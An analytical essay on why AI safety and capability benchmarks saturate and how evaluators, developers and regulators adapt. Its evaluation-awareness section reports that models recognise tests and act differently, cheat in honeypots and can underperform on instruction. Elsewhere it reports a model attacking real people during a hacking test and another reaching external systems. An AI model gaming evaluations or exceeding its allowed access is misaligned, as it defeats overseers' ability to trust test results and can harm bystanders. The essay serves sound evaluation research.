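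The benchmarks' designers were probably wrong about how long their tests would stay challenging. According to Stanford's 2026 *AI Index*, quoted by Constantin, evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". This is a general remark, though, and doesn't show how long the designers of any particular hacking test expected it to last.

Governments have begun to build replacement tests that the public can't see. US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. If the process works, officials who see the results may get better warning, but outside researchers won't be able to check whether those tests have also become outdated.

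### Where METR's measure of task length stops working

METR's measure of task length, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to results on software tasks of many lengths. A simple version of such a curve is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{b}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours, $h$ is the time horizon, and $b$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The estimate is reliable when the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than $h$. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data.

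Suppose the longest tasks all take 12 hours, a model succeeds at 70% of them, and $b$ is 1. The odds of success are then 70 to 30, so the best estimate of $h$ is 28 hours. The uncertainty depends on how many such tasks there are:

| Number of 12-hour tasks | Plausible range for true success rate | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 46% to 94% | 10 to 188 hours |
| 31 | 54% to 86% | 14 to 74 hours |
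| 124 | 62% to 78% | 20 to 43 hours |

Even these ranges assume that the curve has the right shape. If $b$ were 0.6 instead of 1, the same 70% would imply a horizon of 49 hours. Repeating each task doesn't help much either, because the result is often the same. METR runs each task six times, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on all six runs and failed another third on all six.

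METR's original suite had 170 tasks, 14 of which took people eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger suite of 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. In its progress report for February, METR already called the new suite "now nearly saturated". In March METR explained that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. For example, when it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

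On 8 May 2026, METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If this was the checkpoint that Epoch describes, the suite reached its limit on the weaker of the two versions.

The 16-hour limit came nearly a year earlier than METR's original trend implied, but about when the newer trend implied. In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. At METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, frontier models would have reached 16 hours in the spring of 2027. At the rate of about tenfold a year that *METR Time Horizons* calculates from METR's January 2026 update, they would have reached 16 hours around June 2026, roughly when the warning appeared. Forecasters had misjudged the speed, but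 by January METR had the data to see that its new suite would not last long.

Replacing an overtaken test suite is expensive. METR usually times a task by paying skilled people to attempt it. Having three people attempt each of 30 new 16-hour tasks would mean paying for 1,440 hours of work before testing any model. Testing a model then takes at least one to two weeks. METR's results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon, and METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

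Longer tasks would also change what the measure means. METR pointed out in January 2026 that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts for months involves other people. A horizon of several months on solitary tasks might be weak evidence of a model's ability to do such work. Measuring very high reliability is harder still. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, METR estimates that it would need about 300 varied tasks in every band of lengths, with faults in fewer than 1% of them. Otherwise, faulty tasks could cap every model's success rate at 98%, which would make the estimated 99% horizon zero for all of them.

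METR has also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on a supply of tasks models can't yet do. Its *Notes* include a July 2026 survey of ways to compare agents by how their performance changes with spending, and an August study of whether discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms have sped up.

### When a developer's own test can't rule a danger out

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's test results and the decisions based on them. Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, include thresholds at which the company considers stronger safeguards. A low score on a good test is one way to show that a model is below a threshold.

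One such test measures how well a model can run an online influence campaign on its own. Anthropic gave it to a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The model scored within the range that the company associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic cautioned that the test appeared saturated and was a simulation. The score can't rule the capability out, but it doesn't establish it either, because a campaign that works in a simulation may fail with real people.

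Manipulation was already a known concern with its own threshold. The card's remark also includes no expected date, so it is better evidence that a test needed replacing than that a forecast was wrong.

For some dangers, expert judgement has taken over much of the role of test scores. According to *Section 2*, from the same online summary of the Mythos Preview card, the policy version that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. In July, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, reasoning that the model was not close to being able to replace the company's own researchers and engineers. Models can't saturate this kind of judgement as they can a fixed test, but outsiders can't repeat it.

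The tests for biological risk have changed in a similar way. In one exercise, teams of specialists worked on research problems with help from Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so a stronger model could still do much better.

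Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model had not reached the next biology threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have counted as reaching it. The exercise leaves room to measure further improvement where a multiple-choice test may not, but it lacks the clear pass mark that such a test can have. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a sudden improvement in advance, because each model looks only modestly better than the last.

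In the same critique, Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold for AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, and Mowshowitz thinks this should have put the model over. A company judging its own product has an interest in staying below a threshold, and it is hard for others to check its decision without an agreed test.

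Outside reviews help, but they have limits. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check its reasoning better than its facts.

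All of this evidence concerns models near the frontier, and much of it is more detailed than anything in the academic studies. It is also selective. AISI withholds the names of models and the details of its riskiest tasks, and evaluators have more reason to write about a test that has become outdated than about one that still works. They may also benefit from showing that testing needs more money. The reports are good evidence that important tests become outdated, sometimes within weeks, but we can't tell from them what share of tests do.

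### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an unusual capability because a model that gains it may score differently on tests of other things, even if the questions and scoring rules stay the same.

The effect depends on what a test is for. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, and an alignment evaluation checks how it behaves when it has a chance to cheat or break a rule. In November 2026 METR published a study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who used AI agents to examine 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart. The models often notice that the environment looks fake, or that the task is a honeypot, a situation evaluators set up to tempt the model into misbehaving. A model that can tell them apart could behave well in alignment evaluations without holding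 back its skills in capability evaluations.

In the tests behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The model may have considered this without believing it or acting on it. The figure also doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real use. If it had the same thought in 90% of ordinary sessions, for example, the thought would barely help distinguish the two.

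Anthropic's own measure is stricter. Its investigators examine a model's internal activity and rate how strongly the model's belief that it is being tested shapes what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored high enough to connect the belief with a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic does not say in which direction those choices moved, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results.

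A small experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two models in a honeypot where they could cheat, and began some runs with an extra sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
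| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor in both versions, so awareness may not explain the whole improvement. But the gap between the models is 23 percentage points without the sentence and 46 with it, so an evaluator who saw only the version with the sentence would have thought the new model had improved about twice as much. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and the author calls it very tentative.

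The author had written only four days earlier that models didn't change their behaviour in this way, and had expected the ability to appear eventually, but not so soon. Evaluators in general had expected evaluation awareness. AISI's 2025 report already cited research in which models could sometimes tell tests from real use.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with their decisions in similar real use, for example when an agent meets a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated didn't significantly change its scores, but a correct explanation of the evaluation's purpose and a false one moved them substantially in opposite directions.

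This may explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added sentence identified the test as a benchmark and also stated that it measured behaviour. The experiments used different models and tasks, so the explanation is only a guess. But it suggests that evaluators should find out what a model infers a test is measuring, as well as whether it has recognised the test.

More realistic tests can reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (May 2026) set tasks in the code that Google's alignment researchers use. Gemini models rarely showed evaluation awareness there, and when they did, it was usually because a prompt encouraged them to think about their situation. Later models may be better at spotting such tests.

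Models can also be wrong about being in a test. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model appears to believe nothing is real.

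Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have learned better conduct in training, or they may have recognised the evaluation. Running the same test again can't settle this, because either would improve the score.

Nearly all of this evidence is about how models behave, and little of it is about whether they hide what they can do. For its 2025 report, UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming. It found none, though in a few cases a model noticed the evaluation and acted differently. The search relied on what models wrote in their reasoning, so it could have missed deliberate underperformance that they didn't write about. Models were able to underperform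 when researchers told them to. So far, evaluation awareness gives evaluators more reason to doubt a good result on an alignment test than a low score on a capability test.

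## Trials of evaluation methods that change with the models

When tests go out of date, evaluators can test more often, write new questions, get more information from the old ones, or search for capabilities without a list of what to look for. Companies and regulators have relied most on testing more often, perhaps because it requires only a rule about when to test again.

### When developers have to test again

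The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. Companies can meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice. The part of the code on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and lighter checks at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. The company chooses these points and has to justify them. They can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, or the tools the model can use.

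A company must redo the full assessment if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing power for answering, and developments that make earlier tests less valid. If the company changes a model on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. It must also send regulators an updated report on its most capable models every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

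Three large developers have published their own rules: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | What prompts a full assessment | Lighter checks | Main change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months since the last risk report; a much more capable public model; a much riskier internal one | None specified | No compute trigger any more |
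| OpenAI | A planned release; evidence that the case for safety no longer holds | "From time to time", for example when it updates a model | New framework in May; another one under revision in August |
| Google DeepMind | First release of a new frontier model; a later version with important new capabilities | After post-training runs | New, lower danger levels that it also tracks |

Anthropic's rules have changed the most. In 2023 the company promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better training methods, so a developer that triples its compute and makes training three times as efficient increases effective compute ninefold. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too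 little time to test thoroughly and improve their evaluation methods.

In 2024, Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. It said that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks" or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic had tried to use a fixed suite, and its reasons for stopping are close to the argument against one. The disadvantage is that outsiders no longer know beforehand which result would count as crossing a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside commentary on the policy's 2026 rewrite, welcomes the new risk reports but notes that they still depend largely on what the company reports about itself.

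The EU code lets a company skip the six-monthly update if a model's capabilities "have not changed", while OpenAI skips it if they haven't "materially" changed. Someone at OpenAI then has to decide which changes are material, possibly without running the tests that would show whether a change is material.

Google DeepMind has a similar difficulty. After a post-training run, it uses factors such as the model's size and general benchmark scores to decide whether the new version needs a full assessment. It may also run lighter versions of its danger tests. If it doesn't, a version with a new dangerous skill but unchanged benchmark scores could pass this first check. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, describes the update as an improvement overall but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

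Retesting recently worked for OpenAI's Astra model. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI ran more tests, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore strengthened its safeguards for the release.

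However, testing before release doesn't protect anyone while the developer is still training and testing the model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model got into external systems during the company's own hacking tests. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

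### How large a safety margin has to be

A model can cross a danger threshold between two tests. Developers try to prevent this with a safety margin, so that a model triggers a warning before it is dangerous.

Suppose a dangerous skill appears when effective compute reaches $C^*$. Evaluators have a warning test that models begin to pass at $C^*/m$, where $m$ is the margin, and they run it every time effective compute has grown by a factor of $s$. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test. By the next test, effective compute is almost $sC^*/m$. The warning still comes in time if

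$$s < m$$

Anthropic's original policy combined a sixfold margin with a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute. The latest possible warning would therefore come when effective compute could still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model became dangerous.

People may also find better prompts or tools after a test. If these are worth a factor of $g$ in compute, the condition becomes $sg < m$. With Anthropic's old figures, $g$ has to stay below 1.5. The tool in the earlier example of compute-equivalent gain was worth a factor of 8, more than five times that limit.

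A schedule based on dates has a different weakness, because its safety depends on the pace of progress. The table shows how much effective compute grows between tests six months apart.

| Growth per year | Growth in six months | Is a sixfold margin enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 3 times | Yes |
| 36 times | 6 times | Only just |
| 81 times | 9 times | No |

Anthropic uses the first and last of these rates to illustrate a doubling in the speed of AI progress. A developer with a six-month schedule and a sixfold margin would go from safe to unsafe after such a doubling, even if it followed its rules exactly. A compute trigger adapts to faster growth, but only if the developer measures everything that contributes to capability. A trigger based on pre-training compute alone would have missed most of the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

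Google DeepMind partly allows for this. It may test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if progress makes its safety buffer too small. It may also move a threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges the model is still far from dangerous. Moving the threshold is reasonable if it was set too low, but a company under commercial pressure could also do so to dismiss a correct warning.

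Nobody has shown how large the margin should be. Anthropic dropped its sixfold figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise number. The European Commission's chapter requires a margin that allows for later improvements, weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments, but it gives no figure. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, which has the advantage of requiring no estimate in units of compute.

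### What a warning test takes for granted

The calculation above assumed that a warning test exists and works. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, examined the assumptions that developers make when they use tests on today's models to rule out dangers in future ones. Three of them determine whether a margin gives any protection:

1. The dangerous capability can't appear unless a precursor has appeared first.
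2. The evaluators' test detects the precursor when a model has it.
3. The precursor appears early enough for evaluators to find it and act.

The first assumption is very plausible for some skills. For example, Barnett and Thiergart say a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they argue that nobody has a good general method for establishing which capabilities must come first. Qu's models are a small counterexample, because they sometimes used an operation correctly in a full solution after failing when tested on that operation alone.

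To detect a precursor, evaluators need a test that measures it and the skill to bring it out. As in their other paper, Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify assuming that evaluators have both when the danger is misuse by people, since evaluators can work with versions of a model that have no safeguards. They see no clear way to justify the assumption for a model that acts on its own, because it might find a method that no human would think of.

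The third assumption fails if both capabilities result from the same underlying change and arrive together, or if the gap between their arrivals is shorter than the interval between tests. The induction forecasts in small models show that all three assumptions can hold for a well-understood skill, but researchers don't yet understand most dangerous capabilities that well.

If each of the three assumptions has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all three hold is only 73%. A warning system that works 73% of the time is still worth having, and Barnett and Thiergart agree that developers should run such tests even when they can't justify the assumptions. But they object to using the results as proof of safety. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

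That standard would probably have stopped frontier development at any time since 2024, which makes it hard to adopt but doesn't show that the criticism is wrong. Their complaint that evaluators had no track record of forecasts may become easier to answer, because the EU code now requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached so far. After a few years, regulators will be able to compare those estimates with what happened.

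### Replacing the questions

More frequent testing doesn't help if models have memorised the questions or can easily answer them all. Some benchmarks therefore add new questions continually. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects recent programming problems with their publication dates, so evaluators can test a model on problems published after its training data ends. This deals with memorisation quite well but does less about saturation, because a model that can solve 95% of last year's unseen problems will probably solve about 95% of this year's, unless someone makes them harder.

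In adversarial collection, people write questions that a current model gets wrong, which keeps the questions hard. Dynabench pioneered this approach on a large scale. But selecting questions this way can make comparisons between models unfair. Suppose models A and B each solve 70% of all the questions people write, and their mistakes are unrelated. If evaluators keep only the questions that A fails, A scores 0% on the test and B scores 70%, although they are equally good. Using several models to select the questions reduces this bias, as long as evaluators don't rank those models by their scores.

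Both methods cost much more to run than the alternatives, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs, UK AISI and elsewhere. The study adds that people take so long to write and check new tasks that it is hard to update benchmarks fast enough to keep up with frontier models. This problem gets worse as tasks get longer, as the earlier METR example illustrates. New questions are also usually the same kind as the old ones, so they can't reveal a skill the benchmark never tested.

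### Why some questions should stay the same

If evaluators replace every question, they can no longer tell whether a change in score comes from the model or from the test. Suppose a model would answer 60% of a large collection of questions correctly, and evaluators test it on two different sets of 100 drawn from that collection. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 7 points, so the scores could easily differ by up to 14 points even though the model hasn't changed. If evaluators use the same 100 questions twice and the model answers consistently, the scores will be the same.

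This is a good reason to keep a core of unchanged questions, like the tasks behind METR's trend, and add new ones. It also helps to test each new model both under fixed conditions, as ARC Prize does with its standard setup, and under conditions that bring out its best performance.

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can put old and new questions on one scale. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly is

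$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. In the following example, all the old questions have a difficulty of 0 and all the new ones have a difficulty of 2.94.

| Model | Ability | Score on old questions | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 model | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 2025 model | 2.94 | 95% | 50% |
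| 2026 model | 4.33 | 98.7% | 80% |

The 2025 model links the two sets of questions because it answered both. Evaluators know its ability from the old questions, and since it gets half of the new ones right, they can infer that the new questions have a difficulty of 2.94. They can then place the 2026 model on the same scale from its score on the new questions alone. On the old questions, the two later models would have scored only 3.7 points apart.

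To link old and new questions, evaluators need to give both sets to the same models for a while, starting before the old questions are saturated. If a model gets every old question right, the formula puts no upper limit on its ability, so the model can't link the two sets.

The simple formula also assumes that one number describes each model's ability and that the same questions are harder for every model. A new training method can break this assumption by making models much better at some kinds of question but not others. Leaked answers also break it, because they make old questions look easier than they are. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* also cites research showing that the reliability of the estimates depends on the number and variety of models tested.

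### Getting more information from old tests

A test score records only whether an answer was right, but evaluators usually have the full transcript of how the model reached it. Two models that both solve a problem may differ in how directly they solved it or how many mistakes they had to correct. Recent studies have tried to use such differences to distinguish models with the same score.

*SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a knockout tournament to compare eight models' answers to each question. A language model acting as judge first sorts the answers roughly by quality, then compares them in pairs, and the winner of each pair goes through to the next round. Between rounds, another language model refines the judge's checklist to help the judge separate answers of similar quality. On one programming task, the judge used the refined checklist to check whether the program validated all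 three of its inputs and rejected values such as 3.0 where it needed whole-number types.

On four saturated benchmarks, the tournament's rankings had correlations of 0.83 to 1.00 with the rankings from judging every possible pair. The tournament cost about $59 instead of $174 for one benchmark. The correlations show only that a short judging procedure agrees with a longer one. On GSM8K, the official scores tended to rank the models in the opposite order from the full judging (a correlation of −0.57). The judge's rankings may reflect real differences in quality or just a preference for a certain style. Chen and colleagues had no results on harder problems that could settle this.

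The October 2026 study *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* made that comparison. It reconstructed what evaluators could have learned at earlier dates if they had had only saturated questions:

1. The researchers took the models from one half-year as references and tried to predict the abilities of models from the next half-year.
2. They treated a question as saturated if the three best reference models all answered it correctly.
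3. They kept only transcripts in which a model had solved a saturated question, so a right or wrong answer could not give anything away.
4. A language model compared pairs of transcripts, and the researchers used the reference models' known abilities to turn its verdicts into predictions for the new models.
5. They checked the predictions against abilities they had measured on the harder questions, using item response theory.

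The main results cover 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The baseline prediction was that each new model would be as capable as the average reference model, since all the models had perfect scores on the questions that counted. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better).

| Subject | Baseline | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
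| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced the squared error 5.3-fold overall, so the typical error fell from 1.17 to 0.51 on the ability scale. By the simple formula above, a model whose ability is underestimated by 0.51 solves about 62% of the problems that evaluators expected it to solve half the time, and a model underestimated by 1.17 solves about 76% of them.

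The baseline was easy to beat because new models can be expected to outperform the average old one. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been a harder test. When the subjects were taken separately, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, not in mathematics or science. Still, three other methods of analyzing the same transcripts did not significantly beat the baseline overall. One of them used simple features such as length, so the judge was probably responding to more than how much a model wrote.

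The judge relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. Without it, the error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity. Companies often hide this reasoning from outsiders, which could make the method least useful for the models that matter most. But in a separate coding test without reasoning, pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

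It did worse when the researchers tested it on earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods. The worst failure came in early 2025, when developers released the first large group of reasoning models. The researchers had calibrated the judge on models from late 2024, and in mathematics it underestimated all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability. Under the simple formula, those models would solve 89% to 95% of the problems that evaluators expected them to solve half the time. The predictions were good for three new models that were not reasoning models.

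The likely cause of the failure is that a new kind of training changed the relationship between how a model works through an easy problem and how well it does on a hard one. The reasoning models' much longer transcripts don't fully explain it. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the squared error fell from 6.20 to 3.37, still far above the 0.24 for the other models. Greater ability doesn't seem to explain it either, since in the main tests the judge was no less accurate for models well above the reference group.

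The method works when the next models resemble the last ones, but evaluators can already forecast fairly well in other ways in those cases. When developers changed how they trained models, its errors were large and in the dangerous direction, which is a serious limitation for safety testing.

### Searching without a list

All the methods described so far start from a capability that somebody has already named. Evaluators have to explore to find others. The most common way to do this is red-teaming, in which people try many approaches to get a model to do something harmful or unexpected.

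*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers. Most got close to zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The policies concentrated on familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The scores cover only what companies had promised, so a company may have done more in practice, and several policies have changed since. The EU code now requires open-ended testing that looks for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

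Red teams have difficulty finding rare behaviour. If a model shows an unexpected ability in one conversation in 100,000, a red team that holds 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. A skilled team can do better by guessing where to look, but then it is again relying on a kind of list of things to test.

Two teams working independently can roughly estimate how many abilities they have both missed. Suppose one finds 40 unexpected abilities, the other finds 30, and 20 are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's abilities, which suggests that it finds about half of all there are, so the total is about 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about 10 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones, but it gives evaluators a starting point that a single list of discoveries can't.

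Language models can take over some of the search for unknown capabilities. In automated capability discovery, which Lu, Hu and Clune proposed in 2025, one model invents tasks for another to attempt, and an automatic judge scores each attempt. The first model then uses the record of earlier tasks to propose something different. Lu and colleagues applied this method to models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. It produced thousands of tasks, which they grouped into dozens of broader abilities and weaknesses. People who checked the automatic scores mostly agreed with them.

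This kind of automated search comes closer than any fixed suite to testing for capabilities that evaluators haven't thought of. But the scientist model has to propose the task and the judge model has to recognise success, so the search could miss an ability that goes well beyond both of them. A new frontier model is the most likely to have such an ability. Developers could use the new model as its own scientist and judge, but they would be relying on a model they don't yet have reason to trust. The search can also show that a model has certain abilities, but not that the search has found them all. Short tasks are also a poor way to discover what an agent could do over several days.

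The widest search happens after release, when millions of people use a model for purposes its developer never considered. With a million conversations a day, the one-in-100,000 ability from the earlier example would appear about ten times daily, but somebody would still have to notice and report it. The European Commission's chapter requires companies to monitor their models after release, and suggests user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and searches of public forums. Companies must also normally give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and usually can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days.

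OpenAI relies on monitoring of this kind for harmful manipulation. It thinks system-level measures such as monitoring may address these risks better than tests before release, and it calls its approach exploratory. That may be right for influence campaigns, which depend on how real people respond. Monitoring would be a poor way to learn that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, because the first sign could be an attack. People who discover a dangerous use also have strong reasons to keep it secret. If the company has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies others have downloaded.
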